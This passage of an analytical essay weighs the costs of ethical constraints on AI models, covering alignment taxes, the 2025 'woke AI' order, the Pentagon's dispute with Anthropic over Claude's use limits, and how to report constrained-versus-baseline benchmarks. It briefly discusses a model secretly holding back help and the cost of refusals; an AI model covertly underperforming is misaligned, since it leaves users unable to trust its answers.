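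The hidden version would probably have scored better on a benchmark, since it interfered with fewer requests. Mowshowitz still thought the visible version was much better for users. Once people know that a model may secretly hold back, everyone who gets an odd answer has reason to suspect sabotage, including the great majority whom the limit never affected. He also thought Anthropic was partly trying to keep rivals from using its model against it. To the extent that he is right, the lost help resulted from a business decision and shouldn't be counted against ethical constraints.

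Alignment burdens developers in ways that users never see. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three parts: a performance tax, which is lost capability; a development tax, which is the money and effort that alignment takes; and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division and shows how the parts can differ. It guesses that training advanced AI to have human values would reduce performance only a little but would take longer to get working than other approaches.

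Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The delay was about nine months the first time and later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

He proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the baseline's score. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. Calculated the same way as in the first example, it should be 30%, because the baseline also writes one answer per task and only the other three are extra.

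This measure converts a benchmark score into an amount of money, which is useful for measuring the side effects of safety training. It doesn't work for filters, because a biologist whose question triggers a classifier can resubmit it a hundred times and still not get Fable's answer.

All three taxes fall on developers and their customers. They leave out effects on other people, although many ethical constraints exist to protect those people. If a model refuses to help a man track his former wife, a test that records only the effect on him will count the refusal as a loss, even though it makes her safer.

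### The "woke AI" order

The American government has fought twice in two years over what makes a model worse. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" for making models less accurate and gives three examples. One image model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another would not make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

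The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Honesty is an ethical constraint, and the order makes it a condition of sale, so it doesn't oppose ethical constraints in general. In effect, it treats truthfulness as part of performance and opposes a different constraint, which it describes as interfering with truthfulness.

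The complaint about Vikings is sound. A user who asks for a historical picture wants an accurate one, and a rule that prevents it makes the model worse at the task. But accuracy can't settle every case. Suppose 60% of the people in some profession are men, and a user asks for a picture of one member. A model could always draw a man because that is the most likely case, draw men 60% of the time to match the statistics, or draw men half the time to treat the sexes alike. No single picture would be inaccurate under any of these policies. The order's only evidence is three anecdotes, which can't show how often such rules distort answers or by how much.

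In December 2025, the White House budget office issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* applied the guidance within the department in May 2026. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes.

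A company can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosure, for example by publishing the standing instructions it gives its model. Disclosure is a sensible answer to disagreement about values because it lets buyers judge for themselves. But Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models. The Brennan Center (2025) objected to the order itself, which was meant to make AI more reliable, and predicted that it would instead make AI less reliable and promote censorship.

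### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second fight was over limits on use. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Department of War but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days on February 24, 2026, to accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused.

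Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass surveillance on moral grounds. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. If he is right about reliability, the limit on weapons withholds a product that would have worked badly, while the limit on surveillance may withhold one that would have worked very well.

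Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in either use, DW reported. He still insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. If he was telling the truth about the military's intentions, neither limit ruled out anything the Pentagon planned to do.

The remaining issue was uncertainty. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's power to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also said that an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad had made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*,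 arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This is a reasonable complaint about military equipment, because an army would rather not depend on a tool whose maker might object halfway through a mission. But a contract term doesn't switch software off, and the reasons reported from the case don't mention Claude ever stopping during an operation. Removing the two limits would not have made the model predictable either. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao calls the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that applies equally to rival models.

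Officials also seem to have rated the constrained product highly. Amodei says that before the deadline they threatened both to label Claude a security risk and to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Even after the ban, the Department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

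In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

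The majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product's function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly limits how its product is used. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, but as of late November the exclusion stood. The rulings concern the Secretary's legal powers and don't settle whether Claude did its work worse than a rival would have.

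### Do small costs matter under competition?

These distinctions may not matter in a competitive market. If customers can switch to a rival that is slightly better or cheaper, a company that keeps its constraints will lose business until it drops them or fails. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too high in such a market, particularly for models that customers reach through their own software, since switching is easy. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

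The argument holds only if customers notice the loss, the loss affects work they care about, and a rival without the constraint is about as good in other respects. Mowshowitz called Fable 5 the best public model when it came out, despite its crude filters and a higher price than Opus. A company with a clear lead can survive a loss in performance that would ruin one of several equal competitors. Some buyers also pay for constraints. A model that broke the truth-seeking principle would lose federal contracts, however well it did on benchmarks.

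Anthropic's most visible commercial loss from its limits came from a customer's demands, not a gap in capability. The company claims that the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

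Delay can matter as much as capability. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Department of War to get new models to its staff within 30 days of public release, and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A supplier that needed three more months for safety work would fail that test even if its model ended up being the best.

So competition can make small costs decisive, but that doesn't make the constrained product worse. Suppose two companies have 50 customers each, and safety limits make both products 10% more expensive. If one company drops its limits and cuts its price, it may take 20 customers from the other. If both do this, each has 50 customers again. The customers pay less, but neither company has gained customers, and the people the limits protected have lost that protection. A rule that bound both companies would remove the competitive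 disadvantage of keeping the limits, though customers would still pay the extra 10%. Leike's warning likewise applied to markets where nobody enforces common standards.

Even a large tax may be tolerable where no market is involved. Leike's example is using AI to do alignment research. If that work would cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost.

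### What a fair comparison should report

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the testers of Fable 5, offers a partial standard. It distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to isolate the model's own ability, from a "practical" one that includes refusals and fallbacks. It recommends that evaluators report the performance a developer can count on as well as the peak score. A buyer needs the practical figure, but measuring how much the filters reduce performance requires both.

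For the invented assistant, a fair report might look like this.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The role | General assistant for the public |
| The constraint and how strict it is | Training to refuse harmful requests; it answered 0 of 50 |
| The baseline | The same model without that training, which answered 50 of 50 |
| Task success where nobody would be wronged | 880 of 950 harmless requests, against 900 |
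| The margin of error on the difference | 20 fewer good answers, give or take about 21 |
| The break-even rate | The constrained version is better if a harmful answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a good answer does good |
| Other costs and who pays them | Extra computing, development spending and delay for the developer; false refusals for users |
| Effects on third parties | The harm that the 50 refusals would prevent in real use |
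| Date and settings | The model version, its filters and its standing instructions on the day of the test |

The margin of error, which treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, is as large as the two-point loss, so 1,000 requests are too few to show that this constraint lowers task success. A headline of "seven points worse" would hide that, because five of those points come from the harmful requests.

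Outsiders can fill in most of these rows for a public model, but usually not the baseline, which is the most important number in the comparison. They won't be able to check it until companies give independent testers access to the unconstrained version or publish both sets of scores.
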